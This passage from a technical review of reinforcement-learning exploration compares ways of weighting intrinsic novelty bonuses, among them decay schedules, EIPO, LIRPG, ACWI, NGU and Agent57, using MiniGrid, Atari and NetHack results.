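An average over the whole history can remain too high for a long time. If the first 100 rollouts each yield a bonus of 100 and the next 100 each yield 10, the average is 55, and the weight falls to 18% of β_s. This may happen after the easy discoveries are over but before the agent has found the goal. Andres and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which averages only the last 1,000 rollouts. Once the early rollouts have left the window, a steady bonus of 10 equals the average and the weight returns to its full value, so a sudden fall in novelty lowers the weight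 only temporarily.

### Results in MiniGrid

Andres and colleagues compared these schedules on five MiniGrid tasks using PPO, with three runs for each combination. In the first three tasks, the agent has to pass through a series of rooms to reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key to open a locked room. In ObstructedMaze, the hardest task, the keys are hidden under boxes.

Besides visit counts and RND, they used a bonus called RIDE, which rewards actions that change the agent's learned features φ of the state, divided by the square root of the visits in the current episode:

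r_int = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖/√n_ep(s′)

The table shows how many million frames the agents needed to reach the best possible average score. A dash means they did not reach it within 30 million frames, or 50 million in ObstructedMaze.

| Bonus and schedule | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 large rooms | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, fixed | 0.93 | 1.87 | – | – | – |
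| Counts, sigmoid | 0.96 | 2.27 | – | 22.91 | – |
| Counts, adaptive | 1.03 | 1.81 | 24.23 | – | – |
| Counts, adaptive with window | 1.03 | 1.81 | 23.63 | – | – |
| RND, fixed | 3.83 | 7.84 | – | 10.83 | – |
| RND, sigmoid | 4.04 | 6.02 | – | 9.24 | – |
| RND, adaptive | 2.02 | 3.21 | – | 6.02 | – |
| RND, adaptive with window | 3.62 | 3.59 | – | 7.47 | – |
| RIDE, fixed | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
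| RIDE, sigmoid | 5.20 | 5.01 | 3.73 | 6.42 | 29.27 |
| RIDE, adaptive | 2.89 | 1.60 | – | 5.93 | 27.65 |
| RIDE, adaptive with window | 2.54 | 1.60 | 3.88 | 4.70 | 28.00 |

Adaptive decay helped RND most. On KeyCorridor, RND needed 10.8 million frames with a fixed weight and 6.0 million with adaptive decay, and it also took about half as long or less on the two easy tasks. But RIDE, which had solved the seven large rooms with a fixed weight, failed there with adaptive decay. Andres and colleagues suggest that RIDE's high early returns kept the average too high. With the sliding window, RIDE solved the task again.

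Adaptive decay with a window was faster than the fixed weight in 9 of the 15 combinations of bonus and task and slightly slower in 2. In the other 4, neither solved the task. The sigmoid was faster than the fixed weight in 6 and slower in 5, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it brought significant gains in almost all scenarios.

Three runs are very few, and the table suggests that luck had a large effect. With the sigmoid, RIDE took more than twice as long on both easy tasks as it did with a fixed weight. If F was the full training budget of at least 20 million frames, the weight was still about 95% of its starting value when the agents solved those tasks. Such a small change probably didn't double the training time. The agents reached 95% of the best score about as early as they did with a fixed weight, so most of the delay came in the last few per cent. A single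 twofold difference is therefore weak evidence. The results for RND with adaptive decay are more convincing, because the difference has the same direction on all three tasks that it solved.

The failures also call for some caution, because each entry is based on the average of three runs and one bad run can be enough for a dash. With the fixed count bonus, two of the three runs did solve the seven large rooms.

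Changing the bonus had a larger effect than any schedule. When Andres and colleagues divided the RND bonus by the square root of the visits in the current episode and kept the weight fixed, RND solved the seven large rooms in 3.6 million frames, KeyCorridor in 4.3 million and ObstructedMaze in 18.5 million. Without the division, RND had not solved the seven large rooms or ObstructedMaze under any schedule. RIDE already includes this division, which explains much of its lead in the table. Without the division, RIDE took 11.4 million frames on KeyCorridor, slightly more than plain RND.

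### When a schedule fails

A schedule fails if the bonus is gone before the agent has found the reward. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reports this for a MiniGrid task with twelve rooms. At a decay rate of 10⁻⁶, the bonus became very small before the agent found any goal, and the agent sometimes learned nothing useful. At half that rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, the bonus stayed too large late in training, and the agent was slower to settle on a good policy.

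For exponential decay, the condition is easy to write down. If the agent takes T steps to find the reward, and needs a weight of at least β_min until then, the decay rate can be at most

κ = ln(β_0/β_min)/T

With T = 10 million, β_0 = 0.05 and β_min = 0.005, this is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. However, the designer doesn't know T in advance, because it differs between tasks and between runs, and a falling weight can itself increase T.

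Standardising advantages gives an agent some protection, because it largely cancels out the weight, including its decay, until the agent finds its first reward. The agent may still need the bonus after that, as the PIES agents did on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Designers can set the decay rate more reliably if they know something about how long the bonus will be useful. In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025), the intrinsic reward guides simulated robots towards an expert's behaviour. Slow decay worked best for the Walker2d and Ant robots, but fast decay worked best for HalfCheetah, where the expert was poor and the agent did better to stop following it early. The researchers knew how good each expert was and chose the rates accordingly. With a novelty bonus, nobody knows beforehand how long it will be useful. A slow start may also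 help. In language-model training, *ICPO* (2025) found that raising the weight gradually before lowering it gave the most stable results.

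## Can the weight be adjusted from the agent's own results?

A schedule requires the designer to guess when the agent will stop needing the bonus. Several methods avoid this guess by adjusting the weight during training according to the extrinsic reward the agent earns. Of these, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) has been tested most broadly. Chen and colleagues, who developed it, compared it with other agents on 61 Atari games.

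### EIPO's constraint

EIPO trains two policies. The task policy, π_task, maximises the extrinsic return alone. The mixed policy, π_mix, maximises the sum of the two rewards, but it must also earn as much extrinsic reward as the best task policy. With β = 1, the problem is

maximise J_ext(π_mix) + J_int(π_mix)

subject to J_ext(π_mix) = max J_ext(π_task)

Under this constraint, the bonus can only decide between policies that are equally good at the task.

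Chen and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, using a Lagrange multiplier. This is a number α, at least zero, that sets how much it costs to break the constraint:

J_ext(π_mix) + J_int(π_mix) + α·[J_ext(π_mix) − J_ext(π_task)]

The algorithm trains π_mix to maximize this expression and adjusts α to minimize it. As long as the mixed policy earns less on the task than the task policy does, the bracket is negative and a larger α makes the total smaller, so α keeps rising.

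Collecting the terms gives

(1 + α)·J_ext(π_mix) + J_int(π_mix) − α·J_ext(π_task)

The mixed policy has no influence on the last term. Dividing the other two by 1 + α leaves

J_ext(π_mix) + (1/(1 + α))·J_int(π_mix)

This is the ordinary mixed objective with a weight of 1/(1 + α). At α = 0 the weight is 1, and at α = 4 it is 0.2. EIPO can therefore lower the weight from its base value but can't raise it above that value, and no finite α removes the bonus completely.

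### How α changes

After some training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

α ← α − 0.005·[J_ext(π_mix) − J_ext(π_task)]

Nobody knows the return of the best possible task policy, so the update uses the return of the current one. If it used the best possible return, α could never fall, because no policy can beat that return. The current task policy may well do worse than the mixed one, and α then falls, which gives the bonus more weight.

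In the earlier example of a loop and a goal, with γ = 0.99, the goal is one action away and gives a reward of 1, while the loop gives a bonus of 0.05 per step, or 5 in total. The goal gives the mixed policy a higher return than the loop once (1 + α)·1 exceeds 5, so α must rise above 4. If α starts at 0.5, as it does in EIPO, and the mixed policy falls short by 1 at every update, α takes 700 updates to reach 4.

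It could take much longer, because Chen and colleagues also clip what they call the derivative of α to between −0.05 and 0.05. If they clip the bracket before multiplying it by 0.005, α can change by only 0.00025 per update, and the same rise takes 14,000 updates. Most Atari runs had 3,000 iterations, and α was updated in at most half of them. At that rate, the effective weight could only move between about 0.53 and 0.89 in a whole run, and much of EIPO's advantage would have to come from something other than the weight. If they clip the change in α instead, the limit makes no difference in this example.

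### Two policies that learn from each other's experience

Playing the game with both policies at every iteration would double the experience needed. EIPO instead alternates between two stages:

1. In the min-stage, the mixed policy plays, and the task policy learns from what happens.
2. In the max-stage, the task policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from what happens.

Each stage lasts until its objective stops improving. The algorithm updates α at the end of each max-stage. Switching stages at every iteration gave worse results. Chen and colleagues think this is because neither policy had enough time to learn.

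A policy can learn from another's experience if the two behave similarly. The algorithm multiplies the value of each action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing it. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1. The same ratio is used to estimate the bracketed term in the update for α. The estimate rises if the mixed policy is more likely than the other policy to choose actions that turned out better than expected on the task.

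The two policies share most of their network, so training one could damage the other. For this reason, the policy that is playing also trains on its own ordinary objective. Chen and colleagues also approximate the value function in the min-stage. The exact formula needs the value of the weighted sum, but the network had trouble learning a value that shifted whenever α changed, so they used the value of the plain sum, which is exact only at α = 0.

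### The corridor with distracting dots

In the small navigation task where dots in a corridor had distracted RND agents from a rewarded spot, EIPO earned more over five runs than either RND or the agent with no bonus. The agent with no bonus earned almost as much as EIPO, and probably missed the spot in some runs.

The multiplier fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, which raised the weight of the bonus. It levelled off over the next 500,000 steps, when the agent found the reward, and then rose. Chen and colleagues present this as a shift from exploring to collecting the reward.

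The later rise fits the formula, but the early fall is harder to explain. If neither policy has found any reward, the bracket is zero and α should not change. Some runs may have occasionally reached the spot before the average return rose noticeably, or errors in the untrained value function may have changed α.

### Results on Atari

EIPO used the RND bonus with both rewards normalised, and the same starting α and step size in every game. In paired comparisons of runs, its probability of beating the agent with no bonus was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), while plain RND's probability of beating that agent was 0.49. EIPO's probability of beating a linear decay of the weight was 0.59. The table gives mean scores for some of the games. Its "normalised" label means RND with both rewards normalised and a fixed weight.

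| Game | No bonus | RND | Normalised | Linear decay | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Yars' Revenge* | 92,556 | 73,411 | 85,852 | 77,850 | 149,710 |
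| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 137,036 |

EIPO kept the gain from the bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* and avoided the loss in *Elevator Action*. In *James Bond*, normalising the extrinsic reward had already removed the loss. In *Gopher*, EIPO lost the large gain that plain RND had brought. EIPO's mean score was lower than that of the agent with no bonus in about a dozen games, though usually only slightly.

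In *Star Gunner* and *Yars' Revenge*, EIPO scored far above both the agent with no bonus and RND, so it did more than pick the better of the two. It also beat RND in the six games where Chen and colleagues had tuned RND's weight separately. They conclude that the weight has to change during training. The multiplier α rose in most games but fell in some, such as *Carnival*, where the score jumped late in training as α dropped. But EIPO also differs from RND in having two policies that learn from each other. A better test of their conclusion would keep both policies and hold α fixed, but they do not report one.

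One alternative explanation for EIPO's results is that keeping the mixed and task policies similar is enough by itself. In a test of this, an agent penalised for differences between the two policies, but without EIPO's constraint, did no better than ordinary normalised RND when each was compared with the agent with no bonus.

### Hard games and a different bonus

A method that reduces the bonus might do well on easy games at the expense of hard ones. Chen and colleagues checked this on the 30 games where RND had beaten the agent with no bonus. They measured each score above random play as a multiple of the no-bonus agent's score above random play:

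| Agent | Mean (95% interval) | Median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 385 (86 to 757) | 1.22 (1.17 to 1.26) |
| RND, both rewards normalised | 427 (87 to 852) | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.14) |
| Linear decay | 384 (84 to 753) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.11) |
| EIPO | 436 (109 to 875) | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.23) |

The means depend almost entirely on one of the 30 games, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent with no bonus scored 0.2 there, so a score of 2,485 counts as roughly 12,000 times as much and adds about 400 to the mean. This also explains why the intervals are so wide.

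The median is more informative, and by that measure EIPO is slightly behind plain RND, although the intervals overlap. The choice of games also favours RND. In these games, EIPO therefore seems to keep part of the benefit of the bonus, but the results don't show that it improves on RND.

With ICM instead of RND, EIPO's gains over the baselines were less consistent. Chen and colleagues tested this combination on six games without changing α's starting value or step size. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes in bright colours when the agent dies. ICM predicts these flashes badly, so the bonus rewards dying. EIPO reduced this harm but did not remove it. In *Enduro*, EIPO with ICM scored poorly because it could not turn the bonus off completely. EIPO with RND had done well in *Enduro*, so either ICM is a worse bonus for this game or the settings for α have to suit the bonus, in which case the designer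 would still have to tune them.

### Learning the bonus itself

EIPO adjusts how much a given bonus counts. A more ambitious approach is to learn the bonus itself. This follows a 2010 proposal by Singh, Lewis and colleagues that the best intrinsic reward is the one that leads an agent learning from it to earn the most extrinsic reward. They searched for it exhaustively, which is impractical for large problems.

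Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with gradients. In their method, LIRPG, a neural network with parameters η assigns every action in every state a bonus between −1 and 1. Training repeats two updates:

1. Change the policy's parameters from θ to θ′, in the direction that increases the return from r_ext + β·r_int.
2. Change η in the direction that would have made θ′ better at the task.

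The second update uses the chain rule:

∇_η J_ext = ∇_θ′ J_ext · ∇_η θ′

The right-hand factor is how a change in the bonus would have changed the policy, and the other is how that change in the policy would have affected the extrinsic return. Suppose the agent turned left and then collected a lot of extrinsic reward. A higher bonus for turning left would have made the policy turn left more often, so the update raises that bonus. If the extrinsic return had been poor, the update would have lowered the bonus. To reduce the amount of experience needed, Zheng and colleagues used the same episode for both updates and corrected for the change in the policy.

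LIRPG was tested on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each. It scored higher than the same agent without a bonus in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. The games were chosen because the ordinary agent already played them well but had not learned them too quickly. None was a standard hard exploration game, so the results give little evidence about how LIRPG performs when rewards are sparse.

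LIRPG also required a search for the weight. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.003 to 0.05 and four values of another coefficient, then reported the best of the 24 combinations. The agent without a bonus used its default settings. With five runs per combination, luck alone could raise the best of the 24 averages by about 0.9 standard deviations of a single run.

The tests on five simulated robots are more convincing because they used the same settings for all five. The agent received its accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs, LIRPG did better than the ordinary agent on four robots but worse on the four-legged Ant. It also did better than an agent given a fixed bonus for every step survived on four robots, and equally well on HalfCheetah.

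In another test, the robots' policies trained on the learned bonus alone, which corresponds to an infinite β. Three robots performed about as well as they did with both rewards, Hopper did worse, and HalfCheetah did better. LIRPG's network learned the bonus from the extrinsic return, so the bonus is a version of the task reward that arrives at every step. These results would be surprising with a novelty bonus.

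### A separate weight for each state

Lee and Chung, in *Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation with Decision Awareness*, kept an existing bonus and adjusted a single coefficient during training to maximise the extrinsic return. They found that in sparse MiniGrid tasks, common bonuses depend heavily on the ratio between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They report that their method (AIMDA) worked stably in several of these tasks without being tuned separately for each one.

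Nguyen and Nguyen learned a different weight for every state. In their method, ACWI, the reward is

r = r_ext + 0.001·w(s)·r_int

where a small network chooses w(s) between 0.1 and 2. The weight β can therefore vary between 0.0001 and 0.002. The bonus comes from ICM, but only steps with an above-average prediction error in the current batch earn any. Because the comparison is always with the current batch, the bonus does not fade as the agent learns, and with a fixed weight it stays about the same size throughout training.

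The network learns to make w(s)·r_int correlate with the extrinsic return that follows. Suppose four states have bonuses of 1, 2, 1 and 2, and are followed by extrinsic returns of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0. With w = 1 everywhere, the correlation is zero. If w rises to 2 in the first two states and falls to 0.1 in the others, the correlation becomes about 0.90. A small penalty pulls w back towards 1 to keep it from reacting to noise.

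This calculation takes much less computation than LIRPG's because it doesn't require working out how the bonus would have changed the policy. But a correlation doesn't show that exploring from a state leads to reward. Discounted returns are higher near the goal, so w can rise there even if the agent has already learned how to reach the goal from that point.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the weights are too high or too low overall, since multiplying all of them by the same number leaves it unchanged. Nguyen and Nguyen report that late in training the weights gathered near the lower limit in two tasks with doors, DoorKey and RedBlueDoors. They interpret this as a sign that the network had learned to suppress exploration when it was no longer useful. The low weights may have had that effect, but the objective does not directly reward lowering the weights overall.

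ACWI was tested on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each, against PPO without a bonus and PPO with ICM at five fixed weights from 0.1 to 2. In DoorKey, RedBlueDoors, UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, ACWI was the best or among the best, learned faster early on and varied less between runs. It is unclear whether the fixed weights were also multiplied by 0.001. If not, even the smallest was 50 times ACWI's maximum, and the comparison would be little help in judging the benefit of adapting the weight.

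ACWI showed no clear advantage in the fifth task, an empty 16×16 room with a goal, and w hardly changed from its starting value. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the extreme rarity of the reward. However, all five tasks give a reward only at the end, and reaching a goal in an empty room should be easier than finding a key and unlocking a door in KeyCorridor. Another possible reason is that no part of an empty room is much more worth exploring than another, so the network has little to learn.

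### Changing the weights within an episode

The right weights can also depend on what the agent is doing. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) studies this in NetHack, a dungeon game that typically takes human winners 10,000 to 100,000 turns. The agent's controller chooses the weights on five rewards and how long to keep them, from 1 to 128 steps. A lower-level policy then chooses actions to maximise the weighted sum. The controller trains only on the task reward.

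The task reward is for revealing new parts of the map. The other four are for returning to a shallower level of the dungeon, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. Designers specified these rewards in advance, so they aren't novelty bonuses, but combining them raises the same problem. Going back up, for example, helps when the agent has missed a side branch but otherwise usually wastes time, and a fixed weight rewards it equally in both cases.

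Each weight has three possible levels, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Matthews and colleagues found that using three levels worked better than letting the controller choose any value between 0 and 1, even though it allows fewer behaviours.

The agents trained for 40 billion steps, with five runs per method. The two-level agent learned more slowly at first but overtook the others after about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher return. It was the only agent that often reached landmarks in both main branches of the dungeon, and it found a third branch about twice as often as the next best agent. An agent that could pursue only one of the five rewards at a time got worse as more rewards became available, while the agent that could mix them generally improved.

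However, the comparison with fixed weights is incomplete. Matthews and colleagues tested the added rewards only one at a time and all together, so a better fixed combination may exist. Testing three values for each of the four added rewards would have meant 81 combinations with five runs each, or over 4 trillion steps at more than 10 billion steps per run.

They also asked whether the controller helps by planning further ahead. Changing its discount factor made little difference in runs of 8 billion steps. Even with a discount factor close to 0.99, the two-level agent did better than an ordinary PPO agent at 0.9995. They concluded that the benefit probably comes from better exploration.

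### Before the first reward

All these methods learn from extrinsic reward, so until the agent finds some, they have no information about which weight is best. This is also when the agent most needs to explore. The table shows what each method's update does in that period.

| Method | What guides the weight or bonus | Before any extrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| EIPO | Difference in task return between two policies | α stays near 0.5, so the weight stays near 0.67 |
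| LIRPG | Effect of the bonus on the extrinsic return | The bonus stays close to its random starting values |
| AIMDA | Extrinsic return | Nothing favours one coefficient over another |
| ACWI | Correlation with later extrinsic return | w stays near 1, so the weight stays near 0.001 |
| Hierarchical behaviour spaces | The controller's task return | The controller has no reason to prefer any weights |

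This may not be a serious problem for EIPO and ACWI, because a fixed weight may be good enough until the first reward. ACWI's agent standardises its advantages, which largely cancels the effect of the weight's overall size until then. In an early comparison of the squares that agents visited, Nguyen and Nguyen found that ACWI covered about as much ground as the best fixed weight, while PPO without a bonus stayed near the start. But the bonus still has to lead the agent to a reward, and neither method can improve the bonus before that happens.

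LIRPG has a bigger problem, since its bonus contains no measure of novelty. Until the agent finds a reward, the bonus arbitrarily favors some actions over others and does not systematically help the agent explore. The robot tests did not reveal this weakness because the extrinsic reward arrived at least every 40 steps, even in the hardest version. The NetHack agent did not face the problem either, because the agent reveals new parts of the map from the start.

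One way around the problem is to learn from other tasks first. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extends the gradient approach from a single run to many "lifetimes", so a new agent starts with a reward function that already contains knowledge about how to explore. In *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments* (2024), Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele use frequent rewards while learning the bonus, but only sparse success signals when testing it on new tasks.

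Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to the weight. At each step, a network with memory receives the two rewards and the agent's action, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Ziki trained the network with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes small random changes to it, trains new agents with the changed versions, and shifts it towards the versions whose agents earned the most extrinsic reward. After the network was trained on two grid worlds, agents using it earned higher final returns than the curiosity-driven agents they were compared with, both in DoorKey rooms of several sizes and in UnlockPickUp. Because the network is trained beforehand, it can apply a learned rule from the first step of a new task. But finding that rule requires training many agents from scratch on earlier tasks, and all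 the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks.

Finding a reward doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the first one may be small. Suppose an agent knows of a reward of 1 nearby but has not yet found one of 100 further away. EIPO's task policy collects the 1, and a mixed policy that keeps exploring collects nothing. The multiplier then rises and the bonus counts for less, although the agent needs to explore more. Agent57, a later Atari agent, runs a similar risk because it chooses among policies with different fixed weights by their extrinsic returns.

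## Can exploration and the task be given to separate policies?

A single weight is hard to choose because the same policy must explore widely enough to find the reward and then stop exploring to collect it. Several methods instead train one or more policies to pursue the bonus and another on the extrinsic reward alone, which can then be used for evaluation. (EIPO also trains a task-only policy, but uses it to adjust the bonus weight for a policy trained on both rewards.) The best policy at β = 0 is by definition the best policy for the task, so in principle a large bonus for the other policies does no harm. It is harder to determine how much the task policy can learn from what the others find.

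### Why a mixed policy cannot simply drop the bonus

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used separate policies because the bonus in their Never Give Up agent (NGU) never fades. They say the exploratory behaviour it produces becomes part of the value function and so "cannot be easily turned off".

Suppose the network gives a value of 6 for going left and 5 for going right. The value for going left may consist of 1 from the task and 5 from future bonuses, while the value for going right may come entirely from the task. The network outputs only the totals, so nobody can subtract the bonus after training.

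Separate value heads for one policy, as in RND, would give separate estimates of intrinsic and extrinsic returns but would not solve the problem. The extrinsic head estimates how much task reward the agent will collect if it keeps following the policy trained on the mixed reward. If that policy usually leads the agent away in search of novelty, the estimate can be low even right next to a goal.

### How Never Give Up works

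NGU builds on R2D2, an agent that learns a value for each action, has a memory, and trains on stored experience from many games running in parallel. It works as follows:

1. The designers fix 32 pairs of a weight β and a discount factor γ. Each pair defines one policy.
2. The system plays 256 copies of the game, each with one of the 32 policies.
3. At every step it computes the bonus and adds it to the game reward, using the weight of the policy that is playing.
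4. A single network learns the action values for all 32 policies. Its inputs include the screen and a code for the policy. They also include the last action and the last two rewards, because the bonus depends on what has already happened in the episode.
5. To measure the score, the system enters the code for β = 0 and takes the action with the highest value.

The first weight is 0 and the last is 0.3. Those in between follow an S-shaped curve,

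β_i = 0.3/(1 + exp(−(2i − 30)/3))

which puts most of them near one end or the other:

| Policy i | Weight β | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9970 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.9964 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.9956 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.9946 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.9935 |
| 31 | 0.30 | 0.9900 |

The task-only policy has the highest discount factor, much as RND discounts the extrinsic reward less than the bonus. The exploratory policies can use a shorter horizon because they receive a bonus at almost every step.

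Two policies would be enough in principle. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used more because the best way to explore and the best way to score may look very different, and they expected training to be more efficient with a range of policies that vary gradually between the two.

In the main version of NGU, each policy, including the task policy, trains only on the games it played itself. When half of each policy's training data came from the other policies, the average result on hard exploration games was slightly worse. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conclude that the policies help one another mainly by sharing a network. What the network learns about the game through exploration is also useful for scoring.

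### Scores with one policy and with 32

The table compares mean scores after 35 billion frames, with three runs per agent. R2D2 uses the same learning algorithm as NGU but no bonus. The single-policy version of NGU trains only on the mixture with β = 0.3.

| Game | Human | R2D2 | NGU, 1 policy | NGU, 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,800 | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,500 | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
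| *Private Eye* | 69,600 | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| *Venture* | 1,200 | 2,000 | 876 | 1,700 |
| *Pong* | 14.6 | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Breakout* | 30.5 | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| *Beam Rider* | 16,900 | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

The advantage of a separate task policy is clearest in *Pong*, where the single mixed policy lost badly and the full agent played almost as well as R2D2. But in *Breakout* and *Beam Rider* the full agent did worse than R2D2, even though its task policy never trained on the bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that what the shared network learns from the bonus still interferes with the task.

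NGU beat the human score in 51 of the 57 games. Its median score was about 1,350% of the human score, compared with about 1,450% for R2D2. It therefore improved results on the hardest games but not on the typical game.

Because the weight is an input, the same trained network can also play at β = 0.3. In *Boxing* it scored 99.7 at β = 0 and 3.8 at β = 0.3, and in *Assault* it scored 34,800 and 1,900. In *Q\*bert* the scores were almost equal. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, it scored more at β = 0.3 (16,800) than at β = 0 (10,400). Opening a door in that game uses up a key and earns 300 points, and the last two doors of the level need keys as well, so the agent has to pass up easy points early on. The task policy should learn to do this, but the reward for waiting comes very late. Training on the task alone gives a policy the right objective but doesn't guarantee that it learns the best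 strategy.

### How many policies, and how large a weight

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also varied the number of policies and the maximum weight. These are the results for the task-only policy in three hard exploration games:

| Policies | Maximum β | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Private Eye* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 11,100 | −1.6 | 40,600 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 7,800 | −1.9 | 38,500 |
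| 16 | 0.3 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 52,000 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 6,900 | 3,300 | 40,600 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 11,300 | 1,300 | 44,500 |

In *Pitfall!*, a single mixed policy scored 9,400, but a task policy that shared its network with one such explorer scored nothing. Learning alongside a good explorer was evidently not enough for the task policy to score in this game.

The differences in *Private Eye* look larger than they are, because once an agent has about 40,000 points, only two large rewards remain, each worth around 30,000.

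The table probably also makes the chosen settings look better than they are. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose 32 policies and a maximum weight of 0.3 by testing settings on eight games, including these three, with three runs per setting. In the other three hard exploration games, which the search did not use, a maximum of 0.2 did at least as well as 0.3 in all three, and 0.5 did better than 0.3 in two. In the games with frequent rewards, the maximum made little difference.

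The designer therefore still has to choose a maximum weight, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the right one depends on the size of the extrinsic reward.

### Agent57: a separate network for each reward

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the same group's next agent, was the first to beat the average human score in all 57 games. Its three main changes to NGU were to double the length of the training sequences, split the network, and let the agent choose among its policies.

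NGU's single network has to output very different values depending on which policy is playing. Agent57 has one network for each reward and adds their outputs:

Q_j = Q_ext,j + β_j·Q_int,j

Both networks estimate returns for the same policy, which takes the action with the highest sum of the two estimates. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues proved that, with exact tables of values, this leads to the same policy as training on the summed reward. The split changes only how easily neural networks can learn the values, since each network can adapt to the size and noise of one reward.

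They tested this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with a coin in a random place. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the task policy should go straight to the coin, while an exploratory policy should avoid it and visit the other squares. With a single network, the β = 0 policy had increasing trouble with this simple task as the maximum weight rose. With two networks, that policy was much less sensitive to the maximum weight.

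The Atari game *Surround* has a similar structure. Trapping the opponent scores a point but returns the player to the start, while wandering leads to new positions. NGU played no better than chance, and splitting the network brought it close to a perfect score.

### Agent57: choosing a policy by its results

NGU plays equally often with all 32 policies, whether or not they are useful. Agent57 chooses with a bandit, a rule that picks among options according to their past payoffs. Before each episode, the bandit does one of two things with equal probability:

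- It picks one of the 32 pairs of β and γ at random.
- It picks the pair with the highest value of (average score) + 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried the pair. Both numbers cover only the last 160 episodes.

The payoff is the undiscounted extrinsic return, so the bonus does not directly affect the choice. The bandit discards older episodes because the policies keep improving. With 32 pairs, the random choices alone give each pair an average of 2.5 tries in every 160 episodes.

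A second bandit chooses the pair for the final evaluation, also by task return. Agent57 can therefore use a policy that pursues some bonus, instead of the β = 0 policy, if it earns more points, as one did in *Montezuma's Revenge* under NGU.

Agent57 also has a wider range of discount factors, from 0.99 to 0.9999. Its first eight policies have weights below 0.0015 and discount factors of 0.997 or more, so they differ mainly in how heavily they discount future rewards.

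This matters in *Skiing*, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the time taken, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate. The bandit soon settled on a high discount factor. At γ = 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its value, compared with 5% at 0.997. The bonus contributed little to the agent's success. An R2D2 agent with no bonus and a fixed γ of 0.9999 scored −4,596, close to the human score of −4,337, while R2D2 with its usual γ of 0.997 scored about −11,000.

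In *Hero*, the best-performing pair generally had a high β and a low γ throughout training. Agent57's family always combines a high β with a low γ, so we can't tell from this alone which one mattered. But R2D2 with a bandit over discount factors and no bonus scored 49,340, while Agent57 scored 114,736, so the bonus probably helped, although Agent57's results varied widely between runs.

In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, the bandit first favoured exploratory policies with low discount factors and later moved to policies with smaller weights and higher discount factors. This resembles a decay schedule, except that the timing depends on the agent's scores.

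The next table shows that the split network and the bandit solve different problems:

| Agent | *Pitfall!* | *Surround* | *Skiing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGU | 7,800 | −9.6 | −22,978 |
| NGU with separate networks | 15,195 | 9.8 | −19,818 |
| NGU with the bandit | 2,980 | −7.6 | −4,052 |
| Agent57 | 18,756 | 9.5 | −4,203 |
| Human | 6,464 | 6.5 | −4,337 |

*Surround* needed the separate networks and *Skiing* needed the bandit. In *Surround*, the bandit could have avoided the bonus by choosing β = 0, but the β = 0 policy had not learned to play.

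### How much of Agent57's success comes from the bonus?

R2D2 with the bandit and no bonus beat the human score in 54 of the 57 games. The three it missed were *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, all hard exploration games. It also had a higher mean score than Agent57 in 44 games, and its median was 2,358% of the human score, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. Many of these differences are small, but they are in the same direction as NGU's results. Even with separate networks and a choice of β = 0, the exploratory policies seem to lower scores in games that do not need them. They take up playing time and some of each network's capacity.

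Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score in every game, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. It passed the human score in 51 of the games within 5 billion frames, and the last game in which it did so was *Skiing*.

### What the faster successor kept

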